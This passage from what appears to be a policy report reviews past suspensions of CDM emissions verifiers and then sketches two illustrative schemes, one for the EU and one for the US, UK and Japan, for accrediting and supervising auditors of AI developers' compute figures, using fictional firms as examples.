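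The clients still bore some of the consequences. In *DNV suspension hits CER issuance pipeline*, Holliday warned of further delays for developers waiting for credits. In September 2009 the Board's accreditation panel was still working on a proposal to protect projects whose verifier had lost its accreditation. Buyers were better protected than the projects in the queue. An analyst whom Eco-Business quoted in 2010 expected TÜV SÜD's suspension to have little immediate effect on prices, since the UN had a long backlog and could issue credits from other projects first.

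Another weakness was that the Board had no fixed scale of punishments. It did not adopt a general policy on verifiers' failings until the meeting at which it suspended SGS, and it asked its staff to propose categories, thresholds and sanctions later. DNV therefore had some reason to be surprised. The Board had decided to name firms under spot check from its 43rd meeting, in 2008, and was also considering fines.

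The suspensions also don't show whether the credits were sound. The assessors' findings concerned staff, reviews and records, and the Board didn't think the SGS inconsistency had changed the number of credits issued. International Rivers' *UN Suspends Another CDM Auditor* is more critical of the firms and cites a WWF scorecard that failed all the major ones. Failing grades for every major firm would suggest a fault in the rules or incentives, which suspending one firm could not correct.

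### Two illustrative designs for compute auditors

The two designs below are illustrations, and no government or organisation has proposed them. They combine parts of the systems above with the emissions system, and they assume about four auditors and ten audits a year. The first is for the EU, and the second is for the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, chosen as examples of countries that cooperate but share no law on the subject.

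| Role | Illustration 1: EU | Illustration 2: three countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the counting rules | European Commission, using a CEN-CENELEC standard | A new joint board of the three governments |
| Checks the auditor's organisation | The NAB in the auditor's country | ANAB, UKAS or the Japan Accreditation Board |
| Tests its skill with compute | A joint team from two other countries and the Joint Research Centre | The joint board's own experts |
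| Admits the auditor | The NAB | The joint board |
| Observes real audits | The NAB with a member of the joint team | An agency of the developer's own government |
| Reads the reports | AI Office | The same agency, with a summary for the board |
| Suspends the auditor | The NAB | The joint board |
| Checks the body that admits | EA and the joint team | The three governments |

#### Illustration 1: a joint team inside the EU

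Suppose Veyrac, the fictional firm in Lyon, applies to COFRAC, the French NAB. COFRAC examines the firm's independence, procedures and records, as it would for any verifier. Germany and the Netherlands each lend an expert who understands large computing systems, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre sends a third. The experts set Veyrac a practice audit on a public supercomputer to see whether its staff find which records are missing.

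The team then recommends a decision. COFRAC can decide differently but has to explain why to the other countries, as medical-device authorities do. COFRAC doesn't have to employ a compute specialist, and outsiders see how it handles every applicant. EA would still evaluate COFRAC's management.

Once a year, the AI Office assigns auditors to developers by lot. Hollin, the fictional developer, still pays for its audit, but it can't reward its auditor, Veyrac, with next year's contract. The AI Office reads every report and reopens some of the files, much as the PCAOB does. It reports any faults to COFRAC, which has three months to respond. If COFRAC suspends Veyrac, the firm can't start new audits, but it may finish those it has begun if another auditor reviews them. Until a developer has a valid opinion, the AI Office treats a figure near the threshold as above it.

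A levy on developers with models above the threshold pays for the tests and the joint team, so COFRAC doesn't need Veyrac's fees to fund its compute work.

Under this design, the regulator and the accreditor would be less separate, since the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre both belong to the Commission. Developers would lose the right to choose their auditor. The EU would have to pass a law first, and experience with medical devices suggests that even four applications could take years if countries don't set aside time for their experts. The EU would also have no way to send assessors into a data centre in the United States or China if that country's government objected, and a developer far above the threshold would lose nothing by refusing an audit.

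#### Illustration 2: a joint board without a common law

In the second design, the three governments sign an agreement and appoint a small board. The board publishes one set of counting rules and one list of approved auditors. A firm must first be accredited as an organisation under ISO/IEC 17029, by ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom or the Japan Accreditation Board. The agreement names only one accreditor per country, so an American firm can't turn to A2LA if ANAB refuses it. Global ACI's arrangement provides the outside check on all three accreditors.

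The board then tests each firm's skill on the same supercomputer records, with the same entries missing. This lets the governments compare firms from different countries without visiting a developer.

To protect secrets, an agency of the developer's own government observes the real audits: the Commerce Department in the United States, the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the AI Safety Institute in Japan. The agency reads the full report and sends the board a summary without the model's details. If the agency finds a serious fault, or an auditor does badly on a later test, the board publicly names the audit firm and investigates it. The board can suspend the firm, following a scale of sanctions published in advance. A suspended firm can finish work in progress, as under the CDM.

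The governments review the board each year. The PCAOB's recent history is a reason to limit what any one government can do between reviews. Each would pay several years of its share in advance, and none could remove members another government had appointed.

The board has no legal power over developers, so they can ignore the audits unless their government requires them by law or contract. Countries also wouldn't directly observe auditors in other countries. Japan would have to trust the Commerce Department's account of an American audit, even though the department might want to protect a leading American company. The same agency observes the auditor and judges the auditor's report, so nobody outside the country could easily tell whether the agency had overlooked a fault.

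Close allies might accept those terms, because they already share some secrets and have other reasons to keep their promises. The United States and China probably wouldn't, because each would want to see the evidence behind the other's summaries, and this design allows governments to withhold that evidence.
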